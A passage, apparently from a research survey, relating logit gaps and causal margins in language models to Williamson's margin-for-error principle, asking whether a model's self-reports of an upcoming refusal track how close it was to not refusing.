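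These predictions of how many tokens flip require running both models on the text, and those runs are enough to count the flips directly. The logit gap helps predict which tokens flip. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts alone and in batches of 32, which slightly changes the rounding. Of 32,640 predictions, 62 flipped, and all 62 were among the 1,405 with a logit gap below 0.05. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that the gap was also the main factor in which tokens flipped when the numerical precision changed, and that the size of the change in the hidden state did not help predict the flips.

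A worst-case margin, the size of the smallest change that causes a flip, has no obvious advantage here. In the compression study, the changes were no more directed towards flips than random noise was, so that smallest change is a poor model of what compression does.

### Knowledge of one's own state

Suppose a model correctly says it is about to refuse a request. Whether it also knows this may depend on how close it was to not refusing. Under the philosopher Timothy Williamson's margin-for-error principle, one knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar cases.

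Williamson used the principle to argue that people can be in a mental state without being able to know it. In his example, someone is cold at dawn, warms up very gradually until noon, and pays attention to the feeling throughout. He first assumes that whenever she is cold, she knows it. The principle implies that if she knows she is cold at one moment, she is still cold at the next, because the two moments are so similar. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that she is cold at noon. Williamson therefore rejects the assumption that she always knows when she is cold.

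Philosophers dispute the principle, which assumes that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning it could not easily have been false. In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) argues that Williamson uses the wrong form of this safety rule and that the right one may be compatible with always knowing one's own states. Srinivasan (2013) defends the principle in *Are We Luminous?*. Its critics say that it needs either an implausible reading of safety or sorites reasoning, the kind that concludes a heap of sand is still a heap after every grain is removed.

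A causal margin is the distance to the nearest state in which the condition fails, so it seems like a natural measure of similarity. If every state within a radius $r$ counts as similar, the model can know that it is about to refuse only if the margin for refusal is larger than $r$. This is only an analogy unless several other things are true.

The nearby states would have to be ones that could easily have occurred, so the experimenter would have to search only differences between real states, such as those caused by rewording the prompt. *Williamson on inexact knowledge* (Mahtani, 2008) adds the related objection that the argument for the principle fails when the relevant quantity is the same in all close cases. If no realistic variation of a prompt would stop the model from refusing, an artificial vector that makes it stop is irrelevant.

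The radius would also have to be based on something other than the margin itself, perhaps the smallest difference in state that the model's self-reports can reliably track. The distance would have to rank cases sensibly too, and rankings of margins can change with the unit and the layer.

Finally, the self-report would have to depend on the state whose margin the experimenter measures. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether the decision and the self-report share part of their computation. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a model can contain information about its own errors that its self-assessment cannot use. An experimenter might therefore measure a large margin that doesn't affect the model's self-report.

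A measure closer to the safety rule would be the length of the shortest change after which the model would no longer refuse but its self-report would still predict a refusal. This distance can't be smaller than the margin for refusal, because the change must also preserve that prediction.

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's self-reports become more accurate as the causal margin grows. In the closest experiments, Lindsey and others inject a concept and ask the model whether it notices, but they don't measure how far the state was from a boundary. A direct test would ask the model which answer it is about to give and compare the accuracy of these reports across prompts with different causal margins but equal logit gaps. The report has to come before the answer because, under Lindsey's criteria, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows,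 a report does not count as introspective if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier output.
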